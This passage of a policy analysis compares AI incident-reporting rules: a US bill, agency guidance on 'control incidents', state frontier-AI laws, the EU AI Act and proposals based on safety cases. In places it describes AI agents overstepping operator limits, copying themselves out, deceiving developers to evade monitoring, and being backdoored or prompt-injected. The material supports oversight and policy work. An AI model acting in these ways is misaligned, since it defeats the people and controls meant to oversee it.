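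In one of the researchers' scenarios, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at cyberattacks and reports it. The government and AI developers then use the same ability to defend critical infrastructure. Reporting before release lets defenders look for flaws while few attackers have access to a comparable model. The Moran bill covers only the reporting step. It requires developers to report to Commerce and lets the Secretary share reports with other agencies, but it does not say which agency must act on them. It does not require outside researchers to report.

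The 2024 design assumes that adequate tests exist or will exist. Many of the experts its designers interviewed complained, without prompting, that the definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. The designers expected this vagueness to lead some companies to report too much to avoid liability, and others to report too little because they feared that a report outside the definition would lose its legal protection.

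A duty to report discoveries also gives companies a reason to run fewer tests, and the bill does not require any testing. Its capability triggers would therefore work best alongside a separate duty to test, such as the retests that a coverage rule might require.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, also treats capabilities as a separate category. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A vulnerability here is a weakness in a model or its safeguards, such as a bypass that works on several products. NIST's workshop slides cover the Forum's work separately from incident reporting. The Moran bill has no trigger for vulnerabilities. Its phrase about circumventing safeguards refers to attempts by the model, so a bypass that a person finds, like the one that led to the shutdown of Fable 5, would count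 only if it revealed a capability under (C) or (E).

### Control incidents and near misses

The October guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), is narrower and defines only events. The main one is the control incident, a significant uninstructed action by an agent that breaches its operator's limits, which may be explicit or implicit. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight will rarely forbid it to take out a loan, but a loan would still breach an implicit limit. Including implicit limits covers actions that no operator thought to prohibit, but people will sometimes disagree afterwards about what the limit was. The action doesn't have to involve a computer break-in. The agencies' examples include moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments.

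The same document defines a near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. An agent that prepared to send data to an outside server but lost its connection first would qualify, and an agent stopped by a firewall at the last moment probably would too. Trigger (F) of the Moran bill would exclude the firewall case because the developer's own control prevented the harm. The agencies include such cases because they can reveal gaps in a company's controls. Their definition is better for learning from failures, but it would produce many more reports.

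Whether an action counts as "uninstructed" depends on its cause rather than its effect. Suppose an agent at a bank emails a list of customers to an outside address. If the agent decided by itself that this would help with its task, the event is a control incident. If it was following a hidden instruction on a web page or an order from a dishonest employee, the event is not a control incident, although the bank loses the same list. The agencies also count the actions of a deliberately backdoored model (one that someone has secretly trained to misbehave on a signal) as instructed.

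This makes sense in guidance written mainly for people who train and test agents. If the agent exceeded its task by itself, they may have to change its training or restrict all similar agents. After a prompt injection, they need to close the route the attacker used. If an employee was dishonest, managers or the police should handle it. National Law Review notes that voluntary reports under the guidance should focus on the unsanctioned action and the explanation for it, rather than only on the compromise of a system.

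A national security rule that borrowed this definition without adding to it would fully cover only one of the main threats, loss of control. A prompt injection will often count as a cybersecurity incident, because an attacker has manipulated the company's system, but misuse by a customer may not. If a customer orders an agent to attack a hospital, the hospital has suffered a cybersecurity incident, but the developer has had neither a cybersecurity incident nor a control incident. The definition also leaves out the theft of weights by a human intruder and cases where a user asks a model for help with a weapon and gets it.

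TechRadar calls the exclusion of prompt injections and backdoored models a blind spot, and adds that the guidance is not addressed to the outside organisations that agents have harmed. NIST may fill part of the gap. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it is considering splitting its general incident guidance into a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice of 2 November, likewise lists misuse among the sources of harm that the agency is studying. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.)

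The definition also lacks a measure of severity. An action must be "significant", but the agencies leave severity scores to future work and ask each organisation to set its own criteria in the meantime. That is acceptable for voluntary guidance, but in a mandatory rule it would let each developer decide what it had to report.

### Two entries in control-list form

The following examples, including their numbers, are invented. They show how the subjects of triggers (B) and (C) could be written as control-list entries.

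| | Stolen weights | Cyber capability |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Weights of a covered model, or any part of them sufficient to run it, in any file format | A covered model with its safeguards off and a standard set of attack tools |
| Parameter | (a) A usable copy leaves the developer's control without authorisation; or (b) unexplained transfers out of a system that stores the weights reach 1% of the file's size within 30 days | The model breaks into a reference network without human help in at least 10 of 20 attempts, each lasting no more than 24 hours |
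| Exclusion note | Published weights; encrypted copies whose key is still secure; transfers to a cloud provider or official tester under a written agreement | A model with fewer than four more successes than the last one the developer reported |
| Reason for control | Theft by a hostile state; an agent copying itself | Attacks on critical infrastructure |

The entry for stolen weights can be precise because a copy either left the developer's control or did not, though investigators may struggle to find out which. The limit on unexplained transfers lets the duty to report begin before they are certain. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so the limit would be 10 gigabytes in 30 days. A thief who stayed just below it would need about eight years to copy the file, or four after compressing it to half its size, and by then the model would probably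 be worth little.

The 1% figure is arbitrary, and it would work badly on servers that also send answers to customers, because their normal traffic could hide a theft. The developer would have to account for that traffic separately or keep a master copy on machines that do little else. An employee who leaves with a hard drive would not affect the network figures, so part (a) applies however the copy gets out. Neither part covers distillation, which would need its own entry, perhaps with a limit on the volume of suspicious queries.

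The seemingly exact numbers in the entry for cyber capability mean nothing until officials specify the reference network, its defences, the standard tools and who checks the result. Even then, a model that succeeds 40% of the time in the long run would, by chance, succeed in at least 10 out of 20 attempts in about a quarter of tests.

If officials publish the network, developers can train their models on it, deliberately or not, and the score stops measuring general ability. If officials keep it secret, developers cannot classify their own models, and self-classification is one of the main attractions of a control list. Officials could publish a practice version for developers and keep a second version secret for government testers. They would have to replace both as real networks changed, much as the Commerce Department had to replace its unit of computer performance.

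The exclusion note prevents repeated reports on near-identical models but still captures small gains that add up. Suppose a developer reports a model with 10 successes, and its next three models score 12, 13 and 14. The developer must report the model that scores 14, because each model is compared with the last one reported. If each were compared with its immediate predecessor, none of the three would qualify. The entry also covers the model rather than any exploit it writes, so a penetration tester who uses it lawfully has nothing to report, which avoids the main fault of the original intrusion-software controls.

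The Moran bill comes fairly close to the first entry. It defines weights as whatever is sufficient to reproduce or use a model, and trigger (B) would need little more than a limit on unexplained transfers and clearer wording about testing environments. Trigger (C) has no parameter and refers to no test. The October guidance defines its events but not their severity. The temporary export entry for AI models that Mayer Brown suggests has the right form, but the firm leaves the parameters to Commerce, and the entry would require a licence rather than a report. If the bill passed, Commerce could add both entries by regulation, but it would need an agreed cyber test before the second could take effect.

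## Setting the threshold by the gravity of the harm

The Moran bill would leave officials and developers to argue about what counts as material help or a serious risk. A rule can avoid some of those arguments by setting a threshold in deaths, injuries or dollars, or by naming the kinds of damage that must be reported. Legislators who write such a rule do not need to measure what a model can do or foresee every way it could misbehave. They must still decide whether a report is triggered by harm that has already happened or by harm that is only likely or possible, and that choice largely determines whether the report arrives in time to be useful.

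### Casualties and dollars in three state laws

In September 2026, CNA explained that no US federal law generally required developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had caused no concrete harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some reports from the developers of "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

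- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it "results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model using "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

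A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model could "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

- it gives "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
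- it acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

Stolen weights and loss of control are reportable only if at least one person is hurt. Only the clause on deception covers an event that has harmed nobody, and it applies only if the model deceives its own developer. It does not cover an agent that lies to an outside company while breaking into its servers.

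The clause on catastrophic risk is ambiguous. Suppose a model gives expert help with a nerve agent, and an attack meant to kill hundreds injures three people. The developer could argue that the catastrophic risk did not materialise, because the attack hurt no more than 50 people. The state could reply that the risk was real and that these injuries resulted from it.

The definition also leaves out many attacks that a government would consider a national security matter. If a foreign military unit used a model to black out a region and an officer approved each step, the damage might exceed $1 billion, but the attack wouldn't fit any of the three kinds of conduct because the model acted under human supervision and obeyed its user. The definition also doesn't combine the damage from separate attacks. If a criminal group used one model for ten attacks that each caused $200 million in damage, the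 total would be $2 billion, but no incident would reach the threshold.

Some risks are excluded altogether, including those from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" and those from lawful activity of the federal government. The first exclusion does not cover Anthropic's defence of Fable 5, which was that other AI models could already do the same things. National security plays no part in deciding whether a developer must report. The reporting provisions mention it only as a reason for officials to be careful about what they publish or pass on.

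Legislators lowered the casualty figure during drafting. A California State Assembly analysis described an earlier version of SB 53 that referred to more than 100 deaths, and Sidhu and colleagues note that New York's law originally used 100 deaths or serious injuries. Both states settled on more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and kept the $1 billion figure. The numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but a casualty threshold has one advantage over the limits on computer performance in export law, because fifty deaths will be as grave in ten years as they are now. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of covered models and developers, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident.

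New York and Illinois have copied California's definitions almost word for word. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments that aligned New York's law with California's, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Carahsoft, a distributor of government software. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. The laws differ mainly in when a report is due and who receives it. The table draws on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and, for Illinois, on an intermediate version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

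| | Deadline | Recipient | Reporting duty begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | New office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| Illinois | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | January 2027 |

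New York's reasonable-belief standard changes less than Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) suggests. The article presents the standard as a significant gain for the state's legislators, because California requires a report only when an incident has definitely occurred. But a New York developer that reasonably believes someone has stolen its weights does not have to report the theft until it also reasonably believes that the theft has hurt someone.

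All three states also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This requirement applies only to events that already meet the definition, so it does not solve the problem.

### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act uses categories of harm instead of a body count. Under Article 3(49), as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these outcomes:

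- a death, or serious damage to someone's health;
- serious disruption to the way critical infrastructure is managed or run, if it cannot be reversed;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents, and to report them "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply, turns this into deadlines. They run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

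- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The developer then has to send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

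The Code evidently treats a theft of weights as more urgent than a death, which is the ranking a national security rule needs. But Article 3(49) doesn't mention theft of weights, and a voluntary code cannot amend the Act. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that copying a file leaves the original intact and so causes no serious harm to property. The Commission could reply that the copy destroys much of the original's commercial value. A signatory would have to report within five days under the Code's timetable, whichever reading is right.

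The European categories omit national security because the EU's founding treaty makes it the sole responsibility of each member state. Article 2(3) of the AI Act therefore leaves the states' national security powers untouched and excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act also rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, so its categories cover what product and rights law already protects, such as health, infrastructure and property.

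The exclusion does not exempt the large developers, since a model sold to the public is not exclusively military even if a defence ministry also buys it. Many of the incidents that worry security officials can be reported to the AI Office under categories other than national security. An attack on a power grid, for example, counts as a disruption of critical infrastructure. But the definition gives no extra weight to a foreign state's involvement, so a theft by an intelligence service falls into the same category, with the same deadline, as a theft by a business rival.

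### The American test for cyber incidents

The closest precedent for a national security threshold on AI incidents is the severity test that the United States has had for cyber incidents since July 2016, when President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 41. The directive defines a significant cyber incident as one "likely to result in demonstrable harm" to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Related incidents can qualify as a group, so ten moderate attacks by one adversary could count as one significant incident.

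A severity schema published with the directive has five levels above a baseline of zero.

| Level | Likely effect on the national interests listed in the directive |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | The event is unsubstantiated or inconsequential |
| 1, low | An effect is unlikely |
| 2, medium | There may be an effect |
| 3, high | A demonstrable effect is likely |
| 4, severe | A significant effect is likely |
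| 5, emergency | There is an imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the government or American lives |

An incident at level 3 or above counts as a significant cyber incident. The schema also records the attacker's observed actions, from preparing an attack to being present in a network or causing damage. Federal agencies, rather than the victim, assign the level. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency scores incidents from 0 to 100 on factors such as the information lost and the difficulty of recovery, then converts the score into a level.

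The test has already covered an espionage case with no known casualties. In December 2020, federal agencies found that intruders had used tampered updates of SolarWinds network software to enter government systems. The agencies called the intrusion a significant cyber incident and set up a joint coordination group under the directive. The same operation would not have qualified under a test that requires death or bodily injury, like the one in California's clause on model weights.

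The directive appears to remain in force. A December 2024 draft of the government's new National Cyber Incident Response Plan still relied on it. The definition would survive even if a president revoked the directive, because Congress put nearly the same one into the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Under that act, the Secretary of Homeland Security decides which incidents meet the definition.

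Legislators could adapt the definition to AI by replacing "cyber incident" with "AI incident", but under the directive, agencies use it to decide when to coordinate their response to incidents they already know about. If it were a reporting threshold, companies would have to judge whether an event was likely to harm foreign relations or public confidence, and few developers employ anyone qualified to do that. "Public confidence" is also very broad, since an embarrassing but harmless error by a popular chatbot might damage it. The levels would therefore be more useful to officials sorting reports they have received than to companies deciding whether to report.

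### An escalation test for AI incidents

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, propose a more detailed test. It is meant to decide when an AI incident needs an international response, which is a higher bar than a report to one's own government, but its parts could also serve in a national rule. They chose eight criteria from 27 candidates found in AI regulation, incident databases, and the rules of fields such as health, nuclear power and finance. An assessor applies them in sequence:

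1. Did AI contribute causally to the incident?
2. Does the incident fall in an excluded domain, such as military use?
3. Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm?
4. Is it part of a pattern of related incidents that should be assessed together?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it on a five-level scale?
6. Could it spread across borders in a way that needs coordinated containment?
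7. Could it leave irreversible harm beyond the country affected?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a poorly controlled risk that matters to other developers or countries?

Each incident leads to escalation, an alert (to share information or offer support), or no action. An incident is escalated immediately if a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or has evaded its developer's control. The same applies if someone takes the weights of a model that would significantly help wrongdoers if its safeguards were removed. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that these events leave little time to intervene, and that no single organisation can see everything that follows from them.

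To find patterns, an assessor looks for a shared root cause among incidents within a set period. The cause can be technical, such as a common model or dataset, or it can be a similar behaviour in several models or a common adversary. This would catch the ten $200 million attacks that the state laws treat separately.

The researchers tried the criteria on ten documented incidents, then varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the outcome changed. Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The escalated incidents included a Chinese-linked group's use of Anthropic's coding tool to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries, and two cases involving Russian military intelligence. One of the Russian cases was a network of more than 280 websites that planted propaganda for AI models to absorb in training. The researchers classed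 an exposed database on Moltbook, an online platform for AI agents, as a strong near miss, and it led only to an alert. Security researchers had reached about 1.5 million access tokens there in under three minutes.

The other two escalations concerned sexualised images made with the Grok image generator and psychological harm to chatbot users. Both are serious, but neither is a national security matter. A security rule that used the criteria would have to restrict which kinds of harm qualify.

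An alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India led to no action, because investigators had not confirmed that AI was involved and the accused already knew some toxicology. That result is reasonable for a system meant to mobilise several governments, but it would be a mistake for a reporting rule, since the developer's records might be the quickest way to find out whether a model had helped. A security rule could still require that AI contributed, but treat credible suspicion as enough when the case involves a weapon.

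The tests help find weaknesses in the wording, but they are weak evidence that the criteria would work in practice, because they covered only ten incidents and the people who wrote the criteria also applied them. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results and recommend exercises with outside participants. None of the ten incidents was a theft of model weights, so the condition that matters most for national security has not been tested on a real case.

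The tests also showed that a reporting duty that falls only on developers would miss some incidents. The Russian influence campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found them, so no report would have been filed even if every AI company had complied fully.

### One theft under two kinds of test

The following invented theft illustrates the difference between actual and likely harm. Days are counted from the moment a thief copies the weights of a model that is very good at cyberattacks.

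| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The thief copies the complete weights |
| 3 | The developer notices a large transfer that it cannot explain |
| 6 | Investigators confirm that a usable copy has left the company |
| 200 | An attack shuts down a hospital network, and delays in treatment injure several patients |
| 260 | Investigators trace the attack to the stolen copy and inform the developer |

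Under California's test of actual harm, the developer has nothing to report on day 6, because nobody has been hurt. The patients' injuries on day 200 make the theft a critical safety incident, but the developer doesn't yet know that its model was involved. It finds out on day 260 and has until day 275 to report. New York's 72-hour deadline would require the report by day 263. This saves only 12 days, and the report could still come more than eight months after the theft was confirmed.

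If the attack had instead disabled a payment system and cost $900 million without injuring anyone, the theft would never have become reportable in any of the three states. The clause on stolen weights requires an injury, and the damage would have been below $1 billion.

A test of likely harm with the same 72-hour deadline would require a report by day 9, and the Code of Practice would require one by day 11. Officials would then have more than six months before the attack to warn hospitals, look for the flaws the model is best at exploiting, and try to find out who has the copy, though they might still fail to prevent the attack.

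A likely-harm test needs careful wording, though. Suppose that on day 6 the best estimate is a 10% chance that the thief will use the model in an attack that seriously injures 1,000 people. The expected number of injuries is 100, twice California's figure, yet probably nobody will be hurt. If "likely" means more probable than not, the developer can truthfully conclude that serious harm is unlikely and not report the theft. California's phrase "foreseeable and material risk" would more clearly cover a 10% chance, but the act uses it to define the risk and then requires harm to occur before most reports are due.

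Directive 41 deals with this partly by counting harm to national security interests. A foreign intelligence service that holds a copy of a leading model has arguably harmed those interests already, whatever it does next. But on day 6 the developer may not know whether the thief is an intelligence service, a business rival or a disgruntled employee.

The conditions for immediate escalation avoid most of this guesswork. They include theft of a dangerous model's weights, so legislators have already decided that such thefts carry enough risk to justify a report. The developer has to establish only that a theft occurred and that the model was dangerous enough, without estimating what the thief will do.

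### When a harm test is the better choice

Supporters of harm thresholds can fairly point out that a likely-harm rule could give an agency more reports than it can handle. If a chatbot handles a billion messages a day and its filter wrongly flags one in a million as help with a weapon, that product alone produces 1,000 false alarms a day. Requiring a report of each possible danger would be unworkable, while requiring reports only after an injury would produce very few.

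This argument is strong for misuse by ordinary customers but weak for theft. Successful thefts of a leading model's weights are presumably rare, so requiring a report of each one would add little to an agency's work. For weapons assistance, the argument's strength is somewhere in between. A rule could limit the number of these reports by requiring one only after the developer's staff have confirmed that the model gave complete, usable help. This would remove nearly all false alarms without waiting for an attack.

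Some also argue that harm thresholds are easier to verify. A death leaves a record, and an official who reads about it can ask the developer why it filed no report. If a company conceals a theft that has hurt no one, officials may never find out. Clear reporting rules also matter to developers, because New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one.

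But the state laws also require somebody to show that the model contributed to the death, and in the hospital case this took 60 days. The developer could still argue that the attackers would have succeeded with a different model. A theft can be easier to establish, because most of the evidence is in the developer's own network records.

A threshold based on harm is easy to enforce because officials already know about an event such as a hospital attack and can check the report, but this also makes the report less valuable to them. Gomez and colleagues observe that early signs of danger are mostly visible only to developers, who have the least reason to disclose them. The developer usually cannot tell whether serious harm has followed, while the people who could assess the harm don't know that anything has happened. A rule that applies only after serious harm therefore requires a report when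 the developer's private knowledge is least useful.

For national security, actual harm seems a poor threshold for reporting theft of model weights, loss of control and confirmed help with weapons of mass destruction. It is more defensible for fraud, harassment and small cyberattacks by customers, but the rule should still count related incidents together. Otherwise, a state could stay below the threshold indefinitely by spreading its operations across hundreds of accounts.

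## Reporting whatever contradicts a national security case

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, would have each developer explain in writing why its model is safe to release, and then report anything that casts doubt on the explanation. He calls the explanation a national security case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model poses no unacceptable threat to national security. Official lists and harm thresholds, by contrast, require lawmakers to decide in advance which events matter for all covered models.

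The idea comes from the safety cases that engineers write in safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

### From claims to incidents

The developer begins with a top claim for each threat, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat. It then breaks the claim into narrower ones about particular people and kinds of attack. In Ortega's example, one narrower claim is that the model cannot help a technically trained person without cyber expertise to find and exploit flaws in a realistic setting. The developer supports each narrower claim with test results. For this one, it might run a trial in which novices look for flaws with and without the model, and show that they do no better with it.

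A reportable incident is "any event which weakens a claim made in a national security case". Suppose a developer has claimed that its model cannot meaningfully help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure. After release, it discovers the model guiding a malicious user through an attack on an electricity substation. That is clear evidence against the claim, so under Ortega's proposal the developer must report it within 24 hours, even if the attack fails. If a chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose of a medicine, the developer doesn't have to report it, because the error doesn't weaken any claim in the case.

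Ortega compares his definition with the OECD's test of whether an event "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. In his example, a developer learns that someone will use its model in an attack meant to disrupt a water treatment plant. The staff on call may know nothing about water systems and be unable to judge how much harm is plausible. With a national security case, they could check the event against claims the developer wrote earlier, when it had time to consult experts.

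This would save time only if the case covered such attacks. Even then, staff would have to decide whether the model's help was "meaningful", and Ortega accepts that some events will remain hard to classify.

His proposal also lets the list of threats grow. After an incident, a government agency could investigate the cause and order changes to the case. In Ortega's longest example, an attacker uses a model against the staff of an electricity grid in a way the developer's case did not cover. The agency orders that developer, and any others with the same gap, to add the threat to their cases. Under the Moran bill, Commerce would need a rulemaking to add a new kind of event.

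### One set of weights, two cases

A general-purpose model has no fixed function that a control list could describe. Ortega's definition avoids this problem by basing the threshold on what the developer claimed about a given model in a given deployment, so officials do not need to list everything the model might do.

Although Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, they would have needed separate cases. Fable's would presumably have relied on filters that stop the public from getting help with cyberattacks, and Mythos's on the vetting of a small group of partners. A member of the public obtaining a working attack tool from Fable would have weakened Fable's case. A partner obtaining the same tool from Mythos to test its own network would have weakened neither case, but an outsider using that partner's stolen login would have weakened Mythos's. A national security case can distinguish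 attackers from defenders by including claims about who uses the model and for what, which the drafters of the intrusion-software controls could not do by describing the software.

Officials would still have to decide which models need a case. Ortega applies the duty to "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose ones that match or exceed the most advanced. This standard is relative, so a model could stop qualifying when better ones appeared, even though it would be as dangerous as before.

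### What the precedents require

Ortega models his proposal on nuclear power, aviation, and research on dangerous organisms, three sectors that could cause thousands of deaths in a short time, as he believes advanced AI could. He argues that all three have clear criteria for what to report, and that these criteria cover events that harmed nobody. The regulators' texts largely support him but contain exceptions he leaves out.

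The federal regulation *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires American reactor operators to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within eight hours about any condition that could have stopped a safety system from doing its job. The rule covers systems that shut down the reactor, remove leftover heat, control radioactive releases or limit the effects of an accident. It applies even if the system wasn't needed at the time. Ortega cites a plant that filed a report in 2024 because its secondary containment, a barrier against radioactive release, had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

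However, an operator need not report the failure of a single component under this provision if redundant equipment in the same system was available. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) explains that operators must report the loss of a whole system even if another system could have done the same job.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets rules for research with recombinant DNA, genetic material that scientists have combined in a laboratory. According to guidance from Colorado State University (2022), a laboratory at the second of four containment levels must immediately report a spill that clearly exposes someone. Laboratories at the two highest levels must immediately report even a potential exposure. Laboratories have 30 days to report other significant problems.

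Ortega gives a spill as an example of an organism escaping containment, which a laboratory must report even if nobody came close to falling ill. But not every spill is an escape, and NKU, a university in Kentucky, tells its researchers that they generally don't need to report minor spills of low-risk agents if containment held and they cleaned up properly.

Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of certain incidents, even if no one was hurt. The list in the eCFR includes a failure of the flight controls and an engine failure that throws out debris anywhere but through the exhaust. Holland & Knight's *NTSB Amends Reporting Requirements* (2010) explains that the board added the engine item because investigators had lost critical evidence when notice came late. A separate rule, the eCFR's *Service difficulty reports*, covers even a false fire warning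 during flight.

These precedents are good evidence that a regulator can require reports of events that harmed nobody. But in all three sectors the regulator decides what is reportable, so the precedents provide less support for the most original part of Ortega's proposal, which is to base much of what is reportable on the company's own claims.

Plants that process nuclear fuel offer a closer precedent. Each operator writes an Integrated Safety Analysis, which identifies possible accidents and the equipment and procedures that prevent them. Under the eCFR's *Reportable Safety Events*, the operator must report within 24 hours if its plant is in a state that the analysis left out, assessed wrongly or described differently, and the plant also fails to meet the NRC's performance requirements. The operator's analysis therefore helps define a reportable event, as in Ortega's proposal, but the regulator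 sets the minimum standard.

### Two changes to the reactor rules

Until January 2001, reactor operators also had to report any condition outside the plant's design basis, roughly the conditions its designers had planned for. This was similar to requiring a report of anything that contradicted the plant's safety documents. According to an NRC staff paper, the requirement led to some reports of events with little safety significance. The commission deleted it but kept requirements to report more serious conditions, such as an unanalysed condition that "significantly degrades plant safety". A duty to report any event that weakens any claim in a national security case could also produce reports of unimportant events.

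In the same revision, the NRC considered which safety systems should trigger a report when they switch on. Most of the companies that commented wanted to rely on each plant's own safety analysis report. The NRC refused and put a single list in the rule for all plants, because the plants had classified the same equipment differently. Several had left emergency diesel generators, which are very important to safety, off their lists of safety features. Most had included fuel building ventilation, which is less important.

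National security cases could vary just as much. Suppose two developers release equally capable models, but only one includes a specific claim about attacks on water utilities in its case. If someone used each model in a minor attack on a water plant, that developer would have to report it, while the other could argue that the attack contradicted nothing in its case. A standard set of claims would reduce the difference, but officials would then be writing part of the list that Ortega hoped to avoid.

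### Whether the analogy holds

Ortega borrows from these sectors mainly because their worst accidents could be as deadly as those involving AI. That justifies strict reporting but does not show that the same kind of definition will work. A reactor operator can list the systems that matter because engineers know the plant's design and can trace how a failed pump might lead to an accident. AI developers cannot trace in the same way how training will lead a general-purpose model to act.

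OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" in guidelines published on 29 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company said it would be hard to make its safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

The laboratory rules seem to transfer best to AI. Biologists may not know what a modified organism would do inside a person, but they can usually tell whether it has left its containment. Similarly, a developer may not know everything an agent can do but can check whether it has left the systems it was supposed to stay in. Claims about containment are therefore probably better triggers for reporting than claims about what a model cannot do.

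The lack of a known design also supports Ortega's approach, because an unexpected ability can contradict a claim that the model lacks it. An official list covers an unexpected ability only if its wording happens to be broad enough. The weakness of Ortega's approach is the evidence for the claims, since a capability test can miss an ability that a determined user later finds.

### The incentive to claim little

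Ortega concedes that his proposal encourages companies to make fewer claims, since they would then have fewer incidents to report. As one possible answer, he suggests that the agency review cases before release and insist on some high-level claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. If a novice then used the model to create and spread malware, the event would weaken that claim even if the case never mentioned malware. It would also weaken any claim that the developer had considered every relevant threat.

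This addresses omissions well, but it makes the definition less clear. "Unacceptable" is as hard to apply as "material" in the Moran bill, and the more a regime relies on claims that use the word, the less it improves on the OECD's test. Developers could also hedge the narrower claims, for example by writing "the model rarely helps" instead of "the model cannot help", which fewer events would contradict.

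A better solution could follow the rule for fuel plants, which covers plant states that the operator analysed wrongly or not at all. Leaving an accident out of the analysis therefore does not remove the duty to report it. An AI rule could likewise cover an event involving a threat missing from the developer's case, if the event also breached a minimum standard set by officials. One such standard might be that no member of the public gets complete, usable help with a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would then gain nothing by leaving that threat out of its case.

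### How much an event must weaken a claim

Ortega does not set a standard of evidence for deciding whether an event "weakens" a claim, and the wording varies. Elsewhere he describes an incident as an event that weakens "the evidence for a claim or argument chain". Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025), which summarizes the proposal, describes a situation that "invalidates" the case by weakening a claim.

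The wording would matter if, for example, a developer found that a software fault had spoiled its trial with novices. The fault would be reportable under the paper's longer wording because it weakens the evidence for the developer's claim, even though there was no attack and the model may be as harmless as claimed. It would probably not be reportable if an event had to invalidate the case.

The word "weakens" leaves unclear how far a developer's confidence in a claim must fall before an event is reportable. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in a claim, then sees an event that is four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to about 83%. The event has weakened the claim, but the claim is still probably true. An event only 1.2 times as likely if the claim is false would reduce confidence from 95% to 94%, which hardly seems worth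 a report. Ten independent events of that kind would reduce it to about 75%, but a developer that judged each one separately might never report any of them.

Few companies could give defensible figures for such a calculation, so a numerical standard would be false precision. The NRC has had a similar problem with "seriously degraded", the phrase its rules use for damage to a plant's main safety barriers, and explains the phrase through examples. In one example from its *Event Report Guidelines*, a plant's radiation readings suggested that between 6 and 12 fuel rods had failed, but inspectors later found holes in about 300. The event was reportable partly because the damage so far exceeded what the operator expected. The NRC's policy since 1983 has also been that operators should report when in doubt.

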